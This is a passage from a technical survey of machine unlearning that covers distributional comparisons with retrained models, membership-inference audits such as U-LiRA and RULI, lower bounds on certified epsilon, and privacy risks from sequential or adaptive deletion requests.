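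The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another way to compare distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, weighted by the first distribution. For the 50–50 split after retraining and the 56–44 split after unlearning, it is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.56) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.44) ≈ 0.007. It has no upper limit, and it grows quickly if one set of models often produces outcomes that the other almost never does. Kristian Georgiev and colleagues apply it to each example's margin, which is the score of the correct label compared with the combined scores of the others. Hayes and colleagues note that KL comparisons of retrained and unlearned models take a lot of computation because they require many of both.

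The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition required 512 unlearned models from each entry. The organisers compared these models' outputs on each forgotten example with those of retrained models and estimated an ε for that example. They lowered the final score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on retained or test data. Membership-inference tests also use pairs of unlearned and retrained models.

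### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train language models in stages, such as general pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that staged training makes it impossible for local unlearning methods to match a retrained model reliably. Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, and the simplest is gradient ascent.

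A model with one weight illustrates the argument. The weight starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway towards that stage's target. The retained stage has target 1, and the stage to be forgotten has target 3. If the retained stage comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the stage to be forgotten comes first, it goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Retraining without the forgotten stage gives 0.5 in both cases.

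Gradient ascent on the forgotten stage's squared error pushes the weight away from 3. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1.1. The first model gets closest to 0.5 after seven steps and the second after four. An operator who doesn't know the order and runs seven steps on both ends up with weights of 0.56 and −0.41, which widens the gap between the models from 0.5 to 0.97.

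Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀,

where the rows of X are the k forgotten inputs, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. The part of the difference that lies along the forgotten inputs grows exponentially, and so does the difference between the models' predictions on test data. Once the average squared difference in predictions exceeds four times the permitted tolerance, at least one of the models must be outside the tolerance around the retrained model.

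The exponential growth is partly a weakness of gradient ascent, because squared error has no maximum, and a sensible operator would stop early. In the one-weight example, stopping when the squared error reaches 6.25, its value after retraining, would correct both models, but the operator would have to know that value. With more weights, stopping early isn't enough. In linear regression, forget-set gradients point only along the forgotten inputs, so they can't remove a difference at right angles to them. A local method could in principle undo the forgotten stage if it came last, because everything it changed lies along those inputs. Later training generally spreads the forgotten stage's influence into other directions.

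Yu and colleagues trained each of five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in separate stages on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three stages in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two related methods.

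The position made a large difference. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 5.3 to 7.9 when the refusals had come earlier, but by only 0.18 when they had come last. Unlearning was slowest for the last position in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on a school math test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

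In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one unsafe answer also suppressed a differently worded answer to the same request. They trained a model on both answers and a refusal in six orders. Both unsafe answers became unlikely in two of the orders, but only the targeted wording did in the other four.

These experiments show that the same unlearning procedure can't make models trained on data in different orders end up the same, but they don't measure how far each model ends up from a retrained one. The theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models, and Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or offer certified guarantees. The result therefore doesn't apply to the Newton updates and the gradient gate described earlier, which all use retained data.

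### The same parameters from different data

Thudi and colleagues object to any comparison of parameters. Under a common definition, a model has unlearned a data point if training without that point could have produced the same parameters. If the operator can forge a training log that omits the point, the original model already meets this definition, so Thudi and colleagues want to define unlearning by the procedure used instead. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but want separate evidence that the operator ran the certified algorithm.

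The adversary in their argument is an operator who has the full training log and wants to avoid retraining. An honest experimenter knows which data went into each run and only wants to find out whether a method works, but part of the argument still applies. In the two-minima example, nobody can tell by inspecting w = 1 whether the deleted point was responsible. Its effect shows only in the frequencies over many runs, so an experimenter can test an unlearning procedure but can't certify a single set of weights.

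The objection is weaker when Thudi and colleagues extend it to distributions. A forger can make the two distributions of models match by changing how often training draws each batch, but an experimenter can prevent this by fixing the sampling rule in advance. Thudi and colleagues ask whether someone with two identical data points could justify doing nothing when one must be deleted. Suppose the one-parameter model was trained on 1, 2, 3 and 3, so its weight is the mean, 2.25. After a request to delete one of the 3s, a forger could keep the weight at 2.25 and claim that training had used the remaining 3 twice as often as the other numbers. Ordinary retraining uses each number equally often and gives 2, so the comparison reveals the difference.

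Forging may also be harder than it first appeared. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that substituted batches often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than normal hardware noise. A verifier could detect these errors by recomputing the training steps. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved for several kinds of model that data points whose gradients closely match a given gradient are extremely rare, so a forger would need unusual data that an auditor might notice.

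### Retraining after every request

In a sequence of deletions, the retained data change with every request, so each round needs its own retrained model. Xiao and colleagues ran such a sequence on CIFAR-10, with eight requests of 1,000 images each. Retraining after every request took 9,854 seconds in total, or about 20 minutes per request. A distributional comparison with 64 retrained models per round would take about a week for all eight rounds on the same hardware.

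They compared retraining with two versions of SALA, which differ in how they estimate the log-odds each image should have after retraining. The full version trains many extra models on different subsets of the data. The faster version, SALA-SMSE, splits the data in half partway through the original training run and trains a separate copy of the network on each half, so that each image is left out of one copy's training. It then merges the copies into the final model.

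SALA-SMSE took 461 seconds for all eight requests, including 50 seconds to prepare the estimates. The full version took 47,715 seconds, nearly five times as long as retraining, because preparing its estimates took 46,212 seconds. At these rates, the full version would become faster than retraining only after about 45 requests, when 45,000 of the 50,000 training images would have been removed. These totals exclude training the original model. The special training run took no longer than a normal one, but an operator with an already trained model would have to train it again to use SALA-SMSE.

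Xiao and colleagues report the quality of the models after the first and eighth requests:

| Method | Requests | Test accuracy | Accuracy on deleted images | ToW | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 1 | 0 |
| SALA | 1 | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.987 | 0.17 |
| SALA-SMSE | 1 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 0.992 | 0.35 |
| Retraining | 8 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 1 | 0 |
| SALA | 8 | 92.6% | 94.7% | 0.964 | 0.15 |
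| SALA-SMSE | 8 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 0.965 | 0.29 |

The retrained model became slightly less accurate on test images, probably because it had 8,000 fewer images to learn from, while the SALA-SMSE model's test accuracy did not fall. The SALA-SMSE model was also 2.6 points more accurate than the retrained model on deleted images, up from 0.1 points after the first request. Both differences suggest that some influence of the deleted images remained and grew over the sequence of requests. One possible cause is that SALA-SMSE estimates its targets once, before any deletion, and reuses them for all eight requests while the retained data shrink.

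DNO gives the opposite result, falling from 0.35 to 0.29. But its reported spread is almost 0.1 in both rounds, so the fall may be due to chance. Even 0.29 is far from matching retraining, although a ToW of 0.965 looks close to perfect.

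## Membership-inference tests

In a membership-inference test, the tester guesses whether the operator trained a model on a particular example and then updated the model to delete it, or retrained the model without it. If updated and retrained models had the same distribution, no test could do better than chance.

### Deleted or never seen

Hayes and colleagues define the test as a game:

1. A challenger trains a model and runs the unlearning procedure on a forget set.
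2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. Heads means picking an example from the forget set, and tails means picking one that was never in the training data.
3. The tester receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin fell.

The tester knows the training method and the unlearning procedure and can draw more data from the same source. The tester can therefore train other models, called shadow models, and study their outputs on deleted and unseen examples.

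Ordinary membership-inference tests are meant for models that have not unlearned anything. They treat high confidence as evidence of membership because models are usually more confident on examples they trained on. This rule can mislead after unlearning. Suppose a model gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.999 if it trained on the picture and 0.9 if it didn't, and an excessive unlearning update lowers the probability to 0.1. An ordinary test would class the picture as unseen, but a tester who knows that unseen pictures of this kind score about 0.9 would recognise 0.1 as a trace of the deletion.

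Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise this objection to tests that learn to separate training examples from unseen ones. A deleted example may resemble neither group, so a test that fails to identify it as a training example does not show that the model has forgotten it. Their own method, which trains no extra models, treats the internal features of the deleted examples as a mixture of those of training examples and unseen ones, and estimates the unseen share. The picture with a probability of 0.1 fits neither part of the mixture, so this estimate could be wrong for it too.

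The result also depends on what the tester can access. In the game above, the tester has only the unlearned model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the unlearned model's outputs alone did a poor job of distinguishing deleted examples from unseen ones, and its attack also uses the original model's outputs.

### One rule for all examples

The cheapest tests, called population tests, apply a single rule to every example. Hayes and colleagues tried several and kept the strongest, which comes from Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues. It works as follows:

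1. Compute the unlearned model's loss on each deleted example and on an equal number of unseen ones.
2. Split both groups in half.
3. Fit a logistic regression that separates the two first halves by their losses.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second halves.

Using a single threshold for all examples takes no extra training, but it ignores how much examples differ in difficulty. Suppose unlearning leaves the log-odds of every deleted example 1 higher than if the model had never seen it. The random seed shifts each example's log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average log-odds varies across examples with a standard deviation of 4. The best single threshold is then right 55% of the time, compared with 84% for a separate threshold for each example.

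### A separate rule for each example

Hayes and colleagues built such a test, U-LiRA, from an attack on ordinary models by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. For each example:

1. Train many shadow models on random datasets that include the example, and have each of them unlearn it. Record the log-odds of the correct label.
2. Train as many models without the example and record the same number.
3. Fit a normal curve to each set of numbers.
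4. Query the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at its log-odds.

The tester guesses that the model was trained on the example if the deletion curve is higher than the other curve at the tested model's log-odds. An example's log-odds might average 3 after deletion and 2 if the model was never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the tested model's log-odds are 3, the deletion curve is 7.4 times as high as the other, so the probability of deletion is 88%.

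The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test with the same false-positive rate can beat one based on this ratio. A false positive here is an unseen example that the tester flags as deleted. The lemma assumes the tester knows the true curves, and a normal curve is sometimes a poor approximation. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the numbers after deletion form two separate peaks. The test was right about 58% of the time with normal curves and nearly 80% with curves that could fit both peaks.

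### Weak and strong tests compared

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then made 40 unlearned versions of each network, each with a different forget set of 200 images from one class. Half of the resulting 10,240 models served as shadow models and the other half as targets.

Before any unlearning, both tests had an accuracy above 78%. For the two best unlearning methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to success, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. One of the two methods, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while preserving its predictions on the retained data. The other fine-tunes on the retained data with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Both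 tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population test, which needs less compute, may be enough to choose between two methods.

The average also hid large differences between images. Hayes and colleagues compared the membership probability U-LiRA assigned to each of the 5,000 images in the class before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some, so a person who asks for deletion can end up more exposed than before.

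Unlearning can also weaken the privacy of people who did not request deletion. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retained data, U-LiRA did better after unlearning than before on nearly 70% of the retained images. With the two best methods, the share was still over half. This is probably because many unlearning methods continue to train on the retained data, which makes the model fit those examples more closely. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with another unlearning method but little impact on retained data with SCRUB. The attack used in that paper learns one rule for all examples, which may be why it missed what U-LiRA found. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes an attack on retained data that compares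 the models from before and after the deletion.

A single unlearned model may also pass by chance, because of the order of its training batches. Hayes and colleagues had 100 models unlearn the same image, changing only the batch order. U-LiRA gave the image an average membership probability above 0.9, but classed it as unseen in ten of the models.

Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs plus 300 of their own: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of private information and 100 false answers. They then unlearned one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private information and the false answers.

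With the random strings, however, U-LiRA could hardly separate deleted strings from unseen ones after two passes of fine-tuning on the retained text. With further passes, its accuracy returned to its starting level, because the losses on the deleted strings had become abnormally large. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from the unlearning batches once its loss reached the average for unseen strings. But the losses of dropped strings kept rising as the model unlearned the others, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

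### Testing the most memorised examples

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, made two changes to this approach in a framework called RULI. The first concerns the comparison. U-LiRA learns what an unseen example looks like from retrained models. In the game, however, the model under test has always been through unlearning, even when the example was never in its training data, and unlearning can change its outputs on unseen examples too. RULI therefore runs two tests:

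- The leakage test uses only unlearned models and asks whether the model unlearned the example or never saw it.
- The efficacy test asks whether an output comes from a model that unlearned the example or from one retrained without it.

The second change is the choice of examples. Most evaluations draw the forget set at random, and most random examples have only a slight influence on the model. Naderloui and colleagues first run an ordinary membership test to find the examples that the model has memorised most strongly. They mix these with weakly memorised examples in the forget set, then test only the strongly memorised ones. They suspect that averaging over a mixed batch weakens the updates needed to unlearn those examples. With 90 shadow models, each example appears about 30 times in each role.

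The score in these tests is the true-positive rate, the share of deleted examples that the tester correctly flags, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples. Blind guessing would score 1%. For gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the leakage test scored 7% on random examples and 22.75% on the most memorised ones. For SCRUB, the scores were 3% and 8.5%. Accuracy on the forget set differed from the retrained model's by 7.75 percentage points for gradient ascent and 7.5 for SCRUB, so comparing accuracies would have missed the difference in leakage.

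A separate experiment on SCRUB measured how much each change contributed. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Test | Random examples from one class | Most memorised examples |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 1.13% | 8.6% |
| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

Most of the gain came from choosing the right examples, and U-LiRA benefited from that choice almost as much as RULI did.

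The results for the method that penalizes weights away from zero show why leakage and efficacy need separate tests. The leakage test performed near chance, with a true-positive rate of 1.4%, but the efficacy test distinguished the method's outputs from a retrained model's with 81% accuracy and a true-positive rate of 23.3%. The method probably changes the outputs on deleted and unseen examples in much the same way, which hides the deletion without making the model resemble a retrained one.

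Naderloui and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models and had them unlearn sequences of seven words or word pieces. The leakage test had a true-positive rate of up to 54%. They think such tests may be impractical for the largest language models because of the number of shadow models required.

### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Written in terms of true positives, the limit that certified removal sets on every test is

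true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

Suppose a test flags an example as deleted in 20% of the models that unlearned it and in 1% of the models retrained without it. If δ = 0, then e^ε must be at least 0.20/0.01 = 20, so ε is at least ln 20, about 3.0. This rules out a claim of ε = 1, under which the test could flag the example in at most 2.7% of the models that unlearned it. A δ of 0.0001 would hardly change the bound on ε.

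The accuracy of this test is only 59.5%, the average of its 20% true-positive rate and 99% true-negative rate. A test with the same accuracy but equal error rates would give ln(0.595/0.405), or about 0.38. Privacy researchers prefer to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because a test that finds few true positives can still prove a large leak if it almost never raises a false alarm.

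Low error rates are hard to measure, though. With 200 deleted and 200 unseen examples, a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% correspond to 40 true positives and 2 false ones. The 95% confidence intervals extend down to 14.7% for the true-positive rate and up to 3.6% for the false-positive rate. Using these limits instead of the measured rates reduces the lower bound on ε from 3.0 to 1.4. The main leakage experiments in RULI used 250 of each type of example. Choosing the threshold to suit the results exaggerates the leak, so the tester must also fix it before seeing them.

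RULI's leakage test requires one more adjustment because it compares two unlearned models. Each may differ from a retrained model by up to a factor of e^ε, so they may differ from each other by up to e^(2ε). For gradient ascent, the 22.75% result means 2ε is at least ln 22.75 ≈ 3.1, so ε is at least about 1.6 before allowing for sampling error.

A test that fails to distinguish deleted examples from unseen ones can't refute a claimed ε. If it flags 1% of each, the lower bound on ε is ln(1%/1%) = 0, which any claimed value satisfies. The test may be too weak, as the population test was for SCRUB.

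### An audit with random forget sets

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a likelihood test of this kind to put a lower bound on ε for the removal of a whole forget set. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and reserved 4,500 training images as candidates for deletion. Each run has four steps:

1. Choose half of the candidates at random. Train on these and on the 40,500 retained images.
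2. Unlearn the chosen half.
3. For every candidate, compare the unlearned model's log-odds with two normal curves, one for deleted and one for unseen, fitted on 50 earlier runs.
4. Name the 1,500 candidates most likely to have been deleted and the 1,500 least likely, and count the correct guesses.

The auditor also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the data, but not which half the run used.

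To turn the count into a bound, suppose the procedure meets the guarantee with δ = 0. The retrained model never sees any candidate, so it is the same for every choice of half. Any two unlearned models are therefore within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. If M choices are equally likely, the auditor can name the right one with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

With six candidates, there are 20 ways to choose three. A blind guess is right 5% of the time, and at ε = 0.5 no auditor can be right more than 12.5% of the time. An auditor who is right much more often than that shows that ε is larger than 0.5. For partly correct guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues count how many choices would agree with a guess in a given number of places. They then report the largest ε at which the probability of an average score at least as high as the observed one is at most 5%. The auditor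 uses the normal curves only to make guesses, so a poor fit makes the audit weaker, but the bound is still valid.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 with candidates drawn at random from all classes.

| Unlearning method | What the auditor guesses about | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 4,500 single images | 142.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 4,500 single images | 81.5 |
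| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 4,500 single images | 79.5 |
| Certified clipping with noise | 6 groups of 750 images | about 0 |

A bound of 142.5 allows probabilities to differ by a factor with 62 digits. Under the paper's formula, an auditor can reach that bound with only about 71% correct guesses. The evidence about each image is modest, but the guarantee covers the entire forget set, so the auditor can combine the evidence from 3,000 images.

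The Hessian-based method comes from Zhang and colleagues. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say its guarantee is for convex losses, and this network's loss isn't convex. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit for networks, but it wouldn't help here because it required noise with a standard deviation of about 98 in the earlier example, and the audit used 0.001. After the update, the network classified 67% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 51% of the test images, which already suggests that much of the deleted images' influence remained. Raising the noise to 0.005 cut the bound to 28.5 and the test accuracy to 42%. At 0.01, the bound was 0.20, but the accuracy was only 19%.

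The result also depends on the data. When the candidates came from different classes than the retained images, the bound for the Hessian-based method fell to 10. Gradient ascent scored 79.5 on the photographs and 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

For certified clipping, the method of Koloskova and colleagues, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed near zero at every setting, even at a nominal ε of 100,000, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. But the audit could not have refuted an ε that large, because with six groups, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would give a bound of only about 3.2. For 4,500 single images, the corresponding maximum is about 1,000.

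The 142.5 and the zero are therefore not directly comparable. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent in nine groups of 500, the bound dropped from around 80 to at most 1.3. They used large groups for the certified method because its noise hides the effect of single images. Smaller groups would probably not have given a higher bound, since on a version of the method with too little noise for a guarantee, groups of 750 gave a bound of 0.112 and groups of 100 only 0.007.

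The small bounds for rewinding, Mu and Klabjan's method, came from an easy test. To meet the conditions of the method's proof, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used the full dataset at every training step, and the resulting network was only about 4% accurate. It had probably memorised very little that an auditor could detect.

### Tighter bounds for convex losses

Sarmasarkar and colleagues then used small convex problems, where the auditor can examine the weights themselves, to find out how much of the gap came from a weak audit. They compared models that had unlearned a forget set with models that had gone through the same procedure with an empty forget set. This comparison is direct, so the bound does not have to be halved.

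For a linear regression with noise added to the trained weights, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 2.5 when the nominal ε was 10, and 4.4 when it was 20. For a Newton update on a loss with one parameter, a nominal ε of 100 gave a lower bound of only 2.3. The operator sets the noise for this update from a worst-case limit on the distance to the retrained model, and the actual distance was at most 22% of that limit. For a logistic loss, the actual distance was about 0.003% of the limit, and the audit found nothing. A large gap between the nominal and audited ε can therefore come from a conservative proof as well as from a weak test.

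The audits of neural networks all assume δ = 0, whereas the certified methods give guarantees with a small positive δ. When δ is positive, the formula adds it once for every possible pattern of guesses. For 3,000 guesses about 4,500 images, the number of patterns has more than 1,900 digits, so even a δ of one in ten billion makes the bound useless. The figure of 142.5 therefore refutes only guarantees with δ = 0. The tests on convex losses that use error rates directly don't have this restriction, because δ enters their formula only once.

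## What guarantees for a sequence of deletions leave out

A membership-inference test compares a model that unlearned an example with one that never saw it. After a series of deletions, the second model could come from either of two hypothetical runs. In one, the training data never included anyone whose data has been deleted. In the other, only the most recently deleted person's data was never included, and everyone else's was added and deleted as it actually was.

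### Two reference models

The first run gives the retrained model. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, call it the cumulative-deletion reference and propose the second run as an alternative, the counterfactual reference. To build the counterfactual reference for the latest request, they remove the requester's data from the original training set, train a model, and answer all the earlier requests with the same procedure as in the actual run. The latest request still triggers an update, but the update deletes nothing.

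The one-parameter example shows how much the two references can differ. Suppose each update moves the weight only halfway to the mean of the retained data, and the operator must delete the 10 and then the 3.

| Run | After training | After deleting 10 | After deleting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Same run, 10 never present | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Same run, 3 never present | 4.33 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
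| Retraining on the retained data | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The final weight is 0.75 away from the retrained one but only 0.04 away from the weight in the run without the 3, because that run keeps almost the same trace of the 10. Noise scaled to 0.04 would hide whether the 3 was ever present but not the 10, which is hidden by the noise added in its own deletion round. That noise had to cover a gap of 1, and the next update halves both the gap and the noise. In general, an earlier certificate stays valid because applying the same later updates to two models can't make them easier to tell apart.

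After many requests, the operator therefore has one certificate for each person who left. Even together, these certificates don't imply the guarantee for the whole group that the cumulative reference gives.

The counterfactual reference also assumes that everyone else who left would have left anyway. If the owner of the 3 leaves only because the owner of the 10 did, a world without the 10 has one fewer request. The number of requests then reveals that the 10 was in the data, no matter how much noise the operator adds to the model, so such requests have to count as one group.

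The main argument for the new reference is that it treats people equally. If an operator trains with differential privacy and ignores all deletion requests, the guarantee under the cumulative reference is strongest after the first request and weakens with each later one, because the model was still trained on everyone's data. When people leave independently, there seems to be little reason to give the first a stronger guarantee than the hundredth.

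### A fixed number of steps per request

Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU), a method from Benarroch and colleagues, starts each round from the last published model. It runs K gradient steps on the retained data, adding normally distributed noise at each one, and publishes the result.

Suppose a request deletes g examples, none with a gradient longer than C. While they are in the data, each step of size η pushes the actual and counterfactual runs at most ηgC further apart. Each step also shrinks the existing gap by a factor ρ = 1 − ημ, where μ is the strong convexity constant. The two effects balance at a gap of gC/μ, and the K steps after the deletion reduce it to at most

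g · ρ^K · C / μ.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of earlier requests, so the noise doesn't have to grow as requests accumulate. Some noise from earlier rounds remains and covers some of the gap. Benarroch and colleagues also prove that the loss in predictive quality levels off, however many requests arrive.

The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and no hidden state. It also assumes that people choose their deletion requests without regard to the published models. The operator must withdraw each model when publishing the next, because the guarantee is pointwise (it applies to each model separately) and doesn't hold against anyone who kept an old copy.

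Benarroch and colleagues tested CoSU on the handwritten digits in FEMNIST, which records who wrote each one. The training set had 279,306 images by 2,480 writers. A logistic regression with 1,280 weights classified the images, using features from a network trained on other images. Each of 100 requests deleted all the images by one randomly chosen writer, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/279,306. Accuracy was 88.4% before the first request.

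| Steps per request | Mean accuracy over the requests | Accuracy at the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| 15 | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| 31 | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| 51 | 87.4% | 86.6% |

Retraining takes 200 steps and gave 88.3% accuracy after the last request. More steps help because they shrink the gap that the noise has to cover. For a writer with the average 113 images, the limit is about 0.052 with five steps and 0.021 with 51. Reusing old noise matters most when there are few steps, and without it, accuracy with five steps fell to 62.1%. The better of two models trained with differential privacy reached 79.6% accuracy and needed no updates.

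In a separate test with 50 single-image deletions, CoSU took five steps per request. Descent-to-Delete, the gradient descent method of Neel and colleagues, took 339 to 344 steps at the same accuracy of about 88.5%. Langevin Unlearning, another noisy gradient method, needed 474 more steps with each request and soon required more computation than retraining. CoSU's saving comes partly from certifying something other than the cumulative reference, which the other two methods certify.

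Benarroch and colleagues write that noise or computation must grow with the number of requests under the cumulative reference. That growth can be slow, as in their own figures for Descent-to-Delete, which show five extra steps over 50 requests. The gradient gate of Shang and colleagues, which also compares each model with a retrained one, rarely needed more than three Newton updates per round.

### One person, several requests

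Benarroch and colleagues also tested what happens when the independence assumption fails. They used 22,460 images from 200 writers, with five steps per request and ε = 1. They ran the process 1,024 times with a target person's images in the data and 1,024 times without them. In the runs without them, the target's requests deleted nothing.

The attacker knows all the other data and reads the final weights. Before the test, the attacker runs both cases without noise and records the direction from one model to the other. A released model's score is its position along that direction. Benarroch and colleagues report leakage as the difference between the average scores in the two cases, in standard deviations. The certified limit was 0.30. At that limit, the best test with equal error rates is right 56% of the time.

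The two targets were an ordinary writer with 101 images and a planted worst case of 16 copies of one mislabeled image. The operator deleted each target in one request or in several consecutive requests, each certified as if it came from a different person.

| Requests | Leakage, planted user | Leakage, ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

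The planted user's leakage was half the certified limit with one request and three times the limit with eight, although every request had a valid certificate. An attacker who saw only the model's loss on the target's images did about as well as one who read the weights.

When eight requests delete two images each, the operator scales the noise to two images at a time, but all 16 have left a trace. Five steps shrink an earlier trace by only about 9%, so by the eighth request the traces can add up to 5.8 times what the noise was meant to cover.

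The ordinary writer leaked almost nothing because real images have much smaller gradients than the proof allows for. A test of only ordinary users would have missed the failure.

The operator can fix this by merging a person's requests, or by certifying them jointly if they arrive at different times. For a long series of equal requests that all belong together, joint certification needs about 10.6 times as much noise with five steps per request and 1.6 times as much with 51 steps. The operator also has to know which requests belong together, and this may be difficult if one person has several accounts or a family decides to leave.

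### Requests that react to a published model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. Such requests are adaptive, and they can break even exact unlearning. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Varun Gupta and five colleagues give an example using SISA, which trains separate sub-models on separate shards of the data.

Suppose the dataset contains every example twice, and the operator distributes the copies at random over three shards. Each sub-model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples in its shard and a blank for all others, and the model outputs the majority answer. An example gets the right label only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Now suppose people delete exactly the examples that the model labels correctly. In every remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so the right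 label gets only one vote out of three and the model fails on all the remaining data. Retraining would redistribute the copies at random and get about two-thirds right.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar weakness in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose sub-model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half the shards. Retraining from scratch would leave either half equally likely to be less accurate, but with SISA the targeted half was less accurate more than half the time. Adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack.

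Their general remedy is to publish outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, such as how it assigns data points to shards. They concede that this guarantee is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

Methods that draw all their noise after the request don't have this problem, because the request can't depend on noise that hasn't been drawn yet. The paper counts the method of Guo and colleagues among them, but that method draws its random vector b before training, so a request made after seeing the model can depend on b. Methods that add fresh noise when they publish a model fit the description better.

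Even retraining from scratch can reveal a deleted record if people decide whether to leave after seeing earlier results. Chourasia and Shah show this with a published sum. Suppose the data are either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. In the first case the sum is −1, so −2 and −1 leave and the new sum is 2. In the second the sum is 1, so 1 and 2 leave and the new sum is −2. An observer who sees only the new sum, but knows how people react, can tell whether the deleted number was −1 or 1, because that number influenced who stayed, even though the operator computed the new sum without it.

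Chourasia and Shah conclude that a model protects people whose records are deleted only if it also protects people whose records remain. They propose comparing each released model with any random model that doesn't depend on the deleted record, instead of with a retrained one. If the releases are differentially private for the remaining records, a guarantee for requests fixed in advance extends to requests that depend on earlier releases, though it weakens with each release the requesters saw.

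### Leaks that build up over later releases

Chourasia and Shah showed that a hidden state can leak a deleted record over many releases, even if all the requests are fixed in advance. Suppose an operator secretly keeps one bit of a deleted record, and every later release includes a random bit that matches it 52% of the time. If the model were retrained instead, that random bit would be a fair coin toss. For any single release, the probabilities in the two cases differ by about 4%, which satisfies a guarantee with ε = 0.05. But after 2,500 releases, the majority of the released bits matches the secret bit about 98% of the time. Chourasia and Shah therefore require the operator to keep no hidden state that deleted records could have influenced.

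That requirement alone doesn't protect against someone who compares releases. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first publishes a random string of bits. When someone requests deletion, it flips each bit where the deleted record has a 1 and publishes the result. Each string looks random on its own, but the two together reveal the record exactly. Chourasia and Shah exclude comparisons with earlier releases, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover what was public before the request. Benarroch and colleagues exclude them by having the operator withdraw the old model.

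### People who did not ask for deletion

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with people whose data remains in the dataset after someone else's is deleted. Suppose a dataset contains ten 0s, twelve 1s and one person's secret number, which is either 0.25 or 0.75. The median of the 23 values is 1. If someone with a 1 has their data deleted, 22 values remain, and the lower of the two middle values is the secret number. Recomputing the median exactly on the remaining data therefore reveals the secret number, even though the person it belongs to didn't request a deletion.

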